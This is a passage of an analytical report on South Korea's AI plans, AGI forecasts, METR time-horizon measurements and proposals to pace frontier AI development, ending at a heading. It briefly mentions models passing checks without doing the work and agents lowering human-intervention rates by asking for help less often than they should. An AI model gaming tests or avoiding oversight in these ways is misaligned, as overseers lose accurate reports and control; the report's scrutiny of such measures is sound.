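That description comes from the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the country's AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028. The committee told the science ministry to draw up plans for an institute, provisionally named the "national superintelligence institute", by the end of June 2026 and to found it by the end of December. The institute would work on AGI and other technologies that could change the global order in AI. It would have top researchers, long-term funding and legal guarantees of independence.

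Despite the name, the committee set no target for superintelligence. It described AGI as AI that learns and reasons for itself and comes close to human-level general intelligence, but did not explain how superintelligence would differ. It justified the institute partly by portraying American research programmes as parts of an "AGI Manhattan Project", although the American government had not adopted the 2024 proposal for such a project.

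In November 2025 Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* reported complaints that the government was pushing ahead with a national AGI institute without working out its structure or funding. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left to meet the target, there was no public sign that the institute had opened. Founding an institute is normally easy, but this one depends on attracting researchers whom foreign companies also want. According to the National AI Committee's figures for 2024, the starting salary for an AI researcher with a doctorate was about 414 million won at one Korean company and over 1.2 billion won at two foreign ones.

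### Third place, then first

The Action Plan has many other dated goals:

| By | Goal | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | A sovereign general-purpose model that can compete internationally | Only by choosing a test, since the committee named none |
| 2028 | Top three in humanoid robots | Depends on whether the ranking is by sales, patents or ability |
| End of 2028 | At least 50,000 advanced AI chips, bought under government leadership | By counting them |
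| 2030 | First in the world in physical AI | As for humanoids |
| 2030 | Top three in AI technology | Depends on the index |
| 2030 | Over 10% of the world market for system chips, up from about 3% | From sales figures |

South Korea and Japan both want to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China. South Korea may already be close. In 2025 the National AI Committee placed it in a group competing for third, with Singapore, Britain and France. South Korea's goal of ranking first in physical AI is far more ambitious, because China has a larger robot industry and a head start in humanoids.

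The National AI Strategy Committee made 326 recommendations, of which 266 were due by the end of 2026. In a large share of them, the committee asks a ministry to write another plan. For physical AI, the science ministry had until the end of March 2026 to explain how the country would obtain world models, foundation models for robots and the chips to run them.

By July the ministry's plans were more specific. 정 (2026), in *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*, reports that it would start developing a Korean world model that year to generate large amounts of artificial training data that obey the laws of physics. The ministry expects one of the world's best foundation models for physical AI within three years. This is a sensible response to the shortage of real data from robots, but robots trained on artificial data will learn any mistakes in the world model's physics. Those mistakes are likely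 to matter most for soft or slippery things such as clothes and wet dishes, which are hard to simulate.

### The turn to frontier models

The short-term project of 2025 grew into a contest to build the sovereign model. By July 2026 four teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif Technologies. The ministry had planned to keep three after August and two after December, and to give each winner 2,000 advanced chips the following year.

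Then, in June, the United States briefly cut off access to Anthropic's strongest models. Kim and Han (2026), in *Government*, report that Korean officials took this as proof that the country needed its own top model. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that month that South Korea had moved past specialised AI for industry and should now compete with the frontier models of the United States and China. His ministry began to reconsider the contest. Officials doubted that sharing chips among several companies was the way to catch up, and one possibility was a single national consortium that included universities and public institutes.

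In September the government set its planned spending on a frontier model at 4.7 trillion won, about half of the AI budget that the ministry had proposed for 2027, according to *Government to Invest KRW 4.7 Trillion in Developing 'Global Frontier AI'* (Joo, 2026). The money would come from the new Future Response Fund. KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026) explains that the fund collects extra tax revenue, mainly from the boom in chips, and invests it in future growth. South Korea would in effect be using its profits from the worldwide AI boom to fund its own model.

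The sum is five times what the ministry had requested for seven years of AGI research. It is about $3.2 billion at the exchange rate the government used in early 2025, less than OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024. It might still be enough for South Korea to follow closely behind the leaders, as DeepSeek did, because repeating a known method costs less than discovering it. When Joo reported the plan, the government had not decided how to distribute the money or whether to connect it with the sovereign model contest.

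The ministry had also promised a model of roughly top-ten standard in the second half of 2026. It planned to offer everyone in the country a free chatbot running on Korean models by the end of the year, and each citizen a personal agent from 2027. These services would give Korean companies users and feedback, which foreign chatbots already have plenty of, but would not bring AGI closer by themselves.

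### The August meeting

On 27 August 2026 the science ministry held a strategy meeting on "the dawn of the artificial general intelligence era". Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming* reports that industry experts expected AGI in the early to mid-2030s. The ministry gave no forecast of its own, though Bae called the AGI era "an inevitable future".

Of the three speakers, Kim Jae-cheol of the university KAIST wanted more computing power, more data and more spending on post-training, when developers refine a model after its basic training. He suggested that public bodies use Korean models and feed the resulting data back into training. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted rules for sharing the costs and benefits of AI among workers, companies, the state and the people whose data it uses. Lee Min-ho of Yonsei University's medical school discussed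 jobs, health care and education, and called for measures to protect young people's employment.

At the meeting, AGI meant AI with general intelligence above human level in many fields. In 2024 the government may have wanted only half an adult's intelligence, and in 2025 it wanted a skilled adult's. Officials have raised the standard while the technology has improved, so expected dates from different years are hard to compare. The difference in definitions soon mattered, because less than three weeks after the meeting, 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*, noted that people were already citing GPT-6 Astra as the first case of AGI. Bae used the occasion to reject calls for South Korea to slow down. He argued that a leading country that adjusts its speed is in a completely different position from one that is still catching up, although he also wanted brakes that work.

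### A colleague and a replacement

Besides large models, the government is paying for AI that assists people and AI that works almost without them. Its "AI research colleague" would be a language model with access to data and tools that helps scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, analyse results and write reports. The National AI Strategy Committee wanted development to start in the first quarter of 2026 and testing in the second. Scientists were to help define the problems, work out the solutions and judge the results. This keeps people in most of the roles that Licklider reserved for them in 1960.

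The ministry also has to collect the know-how of current and retired researchers, including hunches and judgements they never published. A young chemist could then ask the system why an older one would have distrusted a certain measurement. The same records would be just as useful for training an AI to do the research without the young chemist.

A smaller project is openly about autonomy. The ministry is spending 18 billion won until the end of 2027 on agents that plan and carry out complicated work in the real world, with people intervening 10% of the time or less. Money Today's *Under 10% Human Intervention* describes four applications, which 26 companies, universities and institutes are developing:

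- *Breast ultrasound.* The agent obtains the images, analyses them and writes the report as well as a skilled examiner would.
- *Office work.* It learns how a company's work is spread across email, calendars and business software, and solves problems as they come up.
- *Daily companionship.* It responds to a person's feelings and situation and gives practical help.
- *Engineering simulation.* Several agents work together to run and interpret physical simulations automatically.

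According to Asia Business Daily's *IITP to Support Agentic AI Technology Development in Four Key Fields*, the March call for proposals asked only for real-time analysis of ultrasound images, which would leave a person to do the scanning. The winning project will try to automate the scanning too. Each of the four teams gets 4.5 billion won and must deliver a prototype ready for real-world trials. The best one will then receive another year of support.

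### Ten per cent of what?

The human intervention rate is an attractive measure because it seems to show directly how much work an AI has taken over. But it has to be a percentage of something, and neither Money Today's report nor Asia Business Daily's gives a definition. Suppose that an office agent handles 1,000 tasks, each with 20 steps. The target could mean any of the following:

| A person may intervene in 10% of | Tasks that run with no human help |
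|---|---|
| Tasks | 900 |
| Steps, if each step is equally likely to need help | About 120 |
| Steps, if every task needs help exactly twice | None |
| Working time, if a person spends six minutes on each hour-long task | None |

The figure of 120 comes from multiplying probabilities. If an agent gets through each step unaided 90% of the time, it gets through two steps unaided 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and 20 steps about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). To run 90% of 20-step tasks without help, the agent could need a person at only about 0.5% of steps, or one in 190. A target of 10% of steps allows about 19 times as many interventions.

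This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, difficulties tend to cluster, because a misleading email at the start can spoil everything that follows. If the interventions are concentrated in a few hard tasks, many more tasks will run without help than the calculation suggests. At the extreme, an agent that needs help with every step of 100 tasks and no step of the other 900 would meet the 10% target by either measure. A useful report would therefore give the rate for both tasks and steps, and state how long the tasks are.

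The March call paired the 10% figure with a task completion rate of over 95%. Even together, the two figures don't establish how many tasks the agent must complete alone, because the 10% could refer to tasks or to steps. If it refers to tasks, the agent must complete at least 85% of them without human help, since at most 10% can involve help and at most 5% can go unfinished. If it refers to steps, nearly every task could need human help and the agent would still meet both targets.

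An intervention is also harder to define in some applications than in others. If a doctor must sign every ultrasound report, a human makes a decision in every case, even if the doctor never changes a word. A companion talks to its user all the time, so it is unclear which of the user's replies would count as interventions. An agent can also lower its intervention rate by asking for help less often, even when it should ask. For the ultrasound project, the number of missed tumours would be a much better guide than the intervention rate to whether people can safely reduce their oversight.

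The target may also change before the end of 2027. Hong Jin-bae, who heads the agency that funds the project, says it will use "moving target" management because the technology is developing so quickly. This means the funder revises a project's goals as the field advances. The National AI Strategy Committee wanted similar flexibility in public research generally, so that teams could change their plans and get credit for results in the new direction.

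ICOT and DARPA could both have benefited from some of this flexibility. A Korean team that spent 18 months building a planning method would waste much of its money if an American company released a better one in the sixth month. But flexibility also makes failure easier to hide, as ICOT's shifting goals showed. The agency could guard against this by publishing every revision and reporting results against the original 10%, but it would first have to define that figure.

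### Doubling research productivity

The government's largest plan for AI in science is K-Moonshot, which it modelled partly on the American Genesis Mission. It wants to double research productivity by 2030 and complete 12 national missions by 2035. Four of the missions in 과학기술정보통신부's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026), the science ministry's draft strategy of February, concern AI itself:

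| Mission | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientist | Forms creative hypotheses and tests them together with researchers | Makes discoveries entirely by itself |
| Humanoids | Korean robots do housework and care work | Robots live alongside people |
| Physical AI | Core technology for many kinds of robot | Use throughout industry and daily life |
| Chips | Core technology for extremely small and stacked chips | Advanced chips for very large AI models and for devices |

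The ministry describes the chip mission as building fast, low-power processors for artificial superintelligence. This is one of the few parts of the plan where superintelligence affects what Korean engineers will make, though better chips would be useful anyway. The AI scientist shows how the government expects the research colleague to develop, first helping researchers for about five years and then working without them.

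A director for each mission will have wide powers to design projects, reset their goals and decide which continue, much like a DARPA programme manager. The ministry plans to reserve at least 8,000 advanced chips for scientific AI. It expected to have about 500 billion won for the missions in 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Launches Its Own 'Genesis Mission'*. Ministers adopted a detailed roadmap in September 2026. At a seminar two months later, the science ministry promised to standardise and open up research data and to provide more computing power (송, 2026, *과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최…“AI 활용 제도·인프라 전폭 지원”*).

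Unlike the United States, South Korea chose a number to measure research productivity, its share of the world's most cited 1% of papers. That share was 4.1% in 2023, and the goal is 8.2% by 2030, which would rank the country about fifth. Anyone can check the figure, and highly cited papers are often important, but the share has serious gaps as a measure of productivity.

The main one is that productivity means output per unit of money or labour, and the ministry's figure accounts for neither. If South Korea hired twice as many equally good scientists, its share might double even though each scientist achieved no more than before.

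The figure can also stay the same when research improves. Suppose the world publishes 3 million papers a year. The top 1% is then 30,000 papers, and South Korea's 4.1% share is 1,230 of them. If AI doubled every country's output, South Korea would have written 2,460 of the 60,000 papers in the top 1%. Its scientists would be twice as productive, but its share would still be 4.1%. To reach the target, the country has to gain more from AI than its rivals do, and many of them have similar programmes.

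Citations also take years to build up, so any figure available in 2030 will mostly reflect research from the late 2020s. They are a poor guide to the missions too, because a reactor design or a better magnet may earn a lot of money but few citations, particularly if a company keeps the details secret.

The science ministry supports its optimism with a 2025 study in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of that gap may exist because ambitious, well-funded scientists took up AI first. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would shrink as other scientists adopted the same tools.

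Several of the missions have better tests. The ministry wants ten blockbuster drugs developed with AI, a small fusion plant that generates electricity, and solar cells of 800 square centimetres that convert 35% of sunlight into power, all by 2035. A laboratory can measure a solar cell's efficiency in an afternoon, and the result does not depend on other countries' progress.

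## How near general AI is in December 2026

The industry experts at South Korea's ministry meeting in August 2026 expected AGI in the early to mid-2030s. By December, published forecasts for something similar ranged from 2027 to 2040. Some of the forecasters define it differently. They also disagree about how much to conclude from the tests, because AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check.

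### Time horizons

The measurement that forecasters cite most comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The figure describes how hard the task is, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

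1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. The model attempts each task six times, with software tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it passed the check without doing the work.
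4. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at 91% of tasks that take a person 2.7 hours and 9% of tasks that take 270 hours. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks shorter than seven hours.

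GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which was doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth in a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* also calculated tenfold growth but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement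 learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### From 27 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27. The horizon would have to double 2.6 times to get there, and at 3.6 months per doubling that takes about nine and a half months. Other assumptions give other dates:

| Assumption | Horizon reaches a working month |
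|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| 27 hours now, but doubling every seven months, as in early 2025 | June 2028 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter, doubling every 3.6 months | January 2028 |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer, doubling every 3.6 months | April 2027 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR treats the human completion times for its tasks as exact, although it often has only a few attempts at a task and sometimes only an estimate. If those times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by that factor in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and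 the true growth is faster.

The same proportional increase in task length is also not always equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress before 2025 less impressive than it looked. It doesn't weaken the extrapolation from 27 hours in the same way, because difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes, but there are few long tasks to test that on. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more when METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 in January.

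The shortage of long tasks has been a problem all year. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20% but had much less effect on older ones. In May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. Testing a month-long horizon by the same method will be very expensive, since timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 100 months of skilled work.

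Even an AI with a reliable horizon of a month would not be general AI. The people METR times are new to each task, so they resemble freelancers or new employees more than experienced staff who know the project. METR also found that AI does worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people grade the overall quality of its work instead of running automatic checks. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or more.

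METR's newer tests include work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful tests is a normal part of AI research, so the failure to do it is a serious problem for the view that AI will soon take over that research.

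### Freelance projects, office work and unfamiliar games

The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to ordinary employment. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. The work includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

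The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in mid-2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its newest model, about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. This is some of the best evidence for general ability, because no laboratory could reach that score by improving at code alone. On most projects, however, the client would have been better off with the freelancer's version. The score may understate the models' usefulness, because a drawing that needs ten minutes of correction counts as a failure.

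Epoch AI's test on its own office work sets a stricter standard for quality, and all six models failed it in November. In Hong's grading, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would have. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they cannot safely check their own results.

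ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, tests whether a model can learn something new on the spot. People can solve all of its games, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach a perfect score. It did so with an adapter made for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). They count against the objection that models only repeat what they saw in training, but they don't show how well a model copes when the goal is unclear and there is no score, as in much of Epoch's work.

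The most likely explanation for the pattern is reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can immediately check whether an answer is right. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. All three focused mainly on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

None of these tests requires a body, and humanoid robots still need retraining for each new task, as Kuniyoshi wrote. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of a set of tasks on an ordinary computer screen, at about 40 minutes each, but there is no comparable result for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. AGI is therefore much further off if its definition includes physical work than if it covers only work done on a computer.

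### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts that general AI will arrive soon depend heavily on the idea that AI is accelerating its own development, which is hard to test directly. METR used to run trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. In February METR (2026) reported that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trials now tend to understate the benefit. Developers who run several agents at once also cannot reliably say how long each task took.

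METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used the company's internal data, concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

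Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. The main public figure is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's benchmark index, and that index did not distinguish between two models that differed by 17 points on real work. METR saw the redacted evidence and had the right to disclose that there were redactions, so its conclusion deserves more weight than a company's own announcement. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remain very uncertain about how to interpret the data.

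Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in its amended filing for a share sale that it had met the threshold. It said this was because of what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

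In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reasons step by step that if progress has doubled, the researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four without buying chips any faster, the methods must contribute three. They have to improve three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two thirds of progress, the figure is two and a half. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
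2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, discovering methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour (three squared). Discovering them twice as fast takes four times the labour.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

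Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits the result, though people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity. The result is also sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. If labour counted for only a third, the second step would give a range of 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

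A follow-up in November showed how uneven the intern is. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents managed 79% of the work in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work in writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. The newsletter Latent Space had tried GPT-6 Astra before its release and judged it fully capable of an AI engineer's work, so impressions from a few weeks of testing can differ considerably from a company's own records.

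In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues against forecasts that general AI will arrive soon by comparing the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for September's best models. Naam's figures for actual work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages suggests that both sides are partly right. The length of task that agents complete half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. That is far below 27 hours, but the growth is nearly as fast as METR's. The length they complete 80% of the time hardly changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, where they extrapolate well below the two-hour tasks they are based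 on. If they are right, agents are getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones.

Some of the gap comes from the tasks rather than the agents. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis that the data cannot support, whereas skilled people have completed most of METR's tasks. Researchers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds the success rate down. Still, a laboratory has to get its real work done, and at a 46% success rate someone has to supervise the agent.

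Google DeepMind has given conflicting evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. But in an interview on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Google may have changed its mind in those few weeks, or AI may already have been contributing in a way that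 the steady index did not reveal.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

Several forecasters moved their dates in November, nearly all of them closer:

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When | Earlier view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | At most even odds before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Later |
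| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | 2031 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years | No date given |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Superintelligence most of a decade away, or more |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through rapid self-improvement | About 20% chance before 2029 | Not given |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not given |

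The AI Futures Project wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Its forecasters say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced them most. They estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

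They then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste" (a feel for which experiments are worth running) gives AI that can replace human researchers by July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extending the share of the company's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. All four projections depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be. If the redacted evidence turned out to be weak, most of these dates would move together.

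Nextgov/FCW (November 2026) reported the forecasting group Sentinel's changed forecast in *'I was seriously wrong'*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the new dates. That advance is good evidence about AI research to the extent that AI research resembles mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. METR tried and failed to get useful test designs out of AI, which suggests that some AI research does not resemble mathematics in this way. Erdil, a researcher, gave the longer estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November.

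Apart from Erdil's median, these dates fall well before late 2036, the earliest that the White House had thought at all likely in 2016.

### Definitions and bottlenecks

Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2040. AI could replace researchers at an AI company without being able to do physical work, whereas full automation presumably includes jobs like plumbing. Somebody could accept the AI Futures Project's date for the first and Erdil's median for the second without contradiction. Definitions explain less of the disagreement about AI that beats the experts. The AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while Erdil gives a very similar kind of AI about a 20% chance with a deadline one year later.

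There is still disagreement about what might hold AI back. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence. He takes METR's assessment as strong evidence for early automation but only moderate evidence for runaway acceleration.

*Computing power* is the most important bottleneck to runaway acceleration. If a laboratory spends half its research time waiting for experiments, even an AI that did all the thinking instantly could only double the pace. If Anthropic now finds better methods two and a half to three times as fast without much more computing power for experiments, waiting cannot have taken more than 40% of its research time before. As Davidson says, the doubling therefore rules out the strictest bottlenecks but not one that appears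 a little later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers cannot discover them until somebody builds the data centres.

*Data* is a problem wherever answers are hard to check. A model can try a million proofs and learn from the ones that pass, but it may have to wait years to learn whether a research direction was good. Forecasters who expect general AI soon think skill at checkable work will carry over to tasks that require judgement, but mixed results on those tasks suggest that it only partly does.

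*Experiments and physical work* matter less to AI research, which takes place on computers, than to most other sciences. An AI might need fewer clinical trials, or design better ones, but it would still have to wait five years for the results of a trial that follows patients for five years. Somebody would also have to build the laboratories and robots. Even with superhuman AI researchers, physical jobs such as nursing could still need people for years.

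### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows the work, but some people are trying to slow it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and in November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

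If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, waiting two to three months after each one would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months. Progress would slow by a quarter to a third at most, because people could keep working with older models in the meantime. The wait wouldn't undo the doubling METR found at Anthropic, but it would give evaluators time to test a model before the company uses it to develop its successor.

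Amodei opposes a general pause. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make an AI researcher of this kind share human goals. OpenAI likewise wrote in its September report that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, but it is keeping its goal for March 2028.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. AI leaders' public support for a slowdown also carries a legal risk. Subscribers sued four AI companies in September, arguing that this support was an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported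 in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

Foreign competition may be the bigger obstacle. A single 90-day wait could use up the three-month lead that the best public American models have over Chinese ones, if Chinese laboratories did not also wait. Unreleased models let American companies wait longer, but only while those models stay ahead.

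## How the targets compare with what happened

Only two of the seven plans have ended, and both date from the 1980s. For each of the others, the table uses the dated target closest to the plan's main aim, even if that date is still years away.

| Plan | Main dated target | Kind of target | Outcome by December 2026 | Was the date too early or too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Fifth Generation (1982) | By 1992, a computer that makes at least 100 million inferences a second and converses with people | Measured performance and capability | Met on speed. ICOT dropped conversation, and neural networks later overtook the design | Too early |
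| United States, Strategic Computing (1983) | By about 1993, a vehicle that scouts up to 50 km of open country by itself | Capability | Missed | Too early, by at least 12 years |
| United States, Genesis Mission (2025) | By 2035, twice the research productivity | Measured performance, without an agreed measure | Not yet due | Unknown |
| China (2017) | By 2030, the world's main centre of AI innovation | Rank | Not yet due. China is second | Unknown |
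| Japan, Moonshot (2020) | By 2030, one person operating more than 10 avatars | Capability | Overtaken. The council rewrote it in 2025, after one person had run 20 on a simple task | Probably too late |
| Britain and Germany (2025) | By 2030, 20 times the public computing power (Britain) and 10% of output "AI-based" (Germany) | Resources, and the value of an industry | Not yet due. Britain had a twentieth of its target in January, and Germany has not defined its own | Unknown |
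| South Korea (2025) | By 2032, Korean technology for AGI at the level of a skilled adult | Capability | Not yet due. The programme had probably not started at full scale by early 2026 | Unknown, but possibly too late |

### Too early in the 1980s, too cautious since

Planners in both finished programmes expected general abilities too soon. Japan's wanted cheap machine translation by the early 1990s, but Microsoft did not report a system that raters judged as good as professional translators until 2018, and that result covered only news. DARPA's plan for a scout vehicle was also premature, by a slightly smaller margin.

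Official judgements since the mid-2010s, by contrast, look too cautious. In 2016, the White House thought general AI was very unlikely within 20 years. Japan's council did not foresee generative AI in humanoid robots. As recently as 2023, British officials drew up scenarios for 2030, and AI has already passed the mid-range ones.

There are exceptions in both periods. DARPA's researchers reached a 1,000-word vocabulary in speech recognition a year early. In 2000 Congress set a goal for unmanned combat vehicles that the Army missed completely, and Japan seems more likely to miss its target of 10 million robots by 2040 than to reach it early. Planners may expect too much of machines that move, even when they underestimate progress in software. That can't be the full explanation, because translation and dictation didn't involve moving machines and still took decades longer than planned.

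Planners may have extrapolated from their own recent past. Expert systems were a recent success in 1981, whereas the White House in 2016 could look back on 60 years of failed predictions. This is only a guess, because it rests on comparing two programmes with a handful of statements.

### Why "at least decades" still stands

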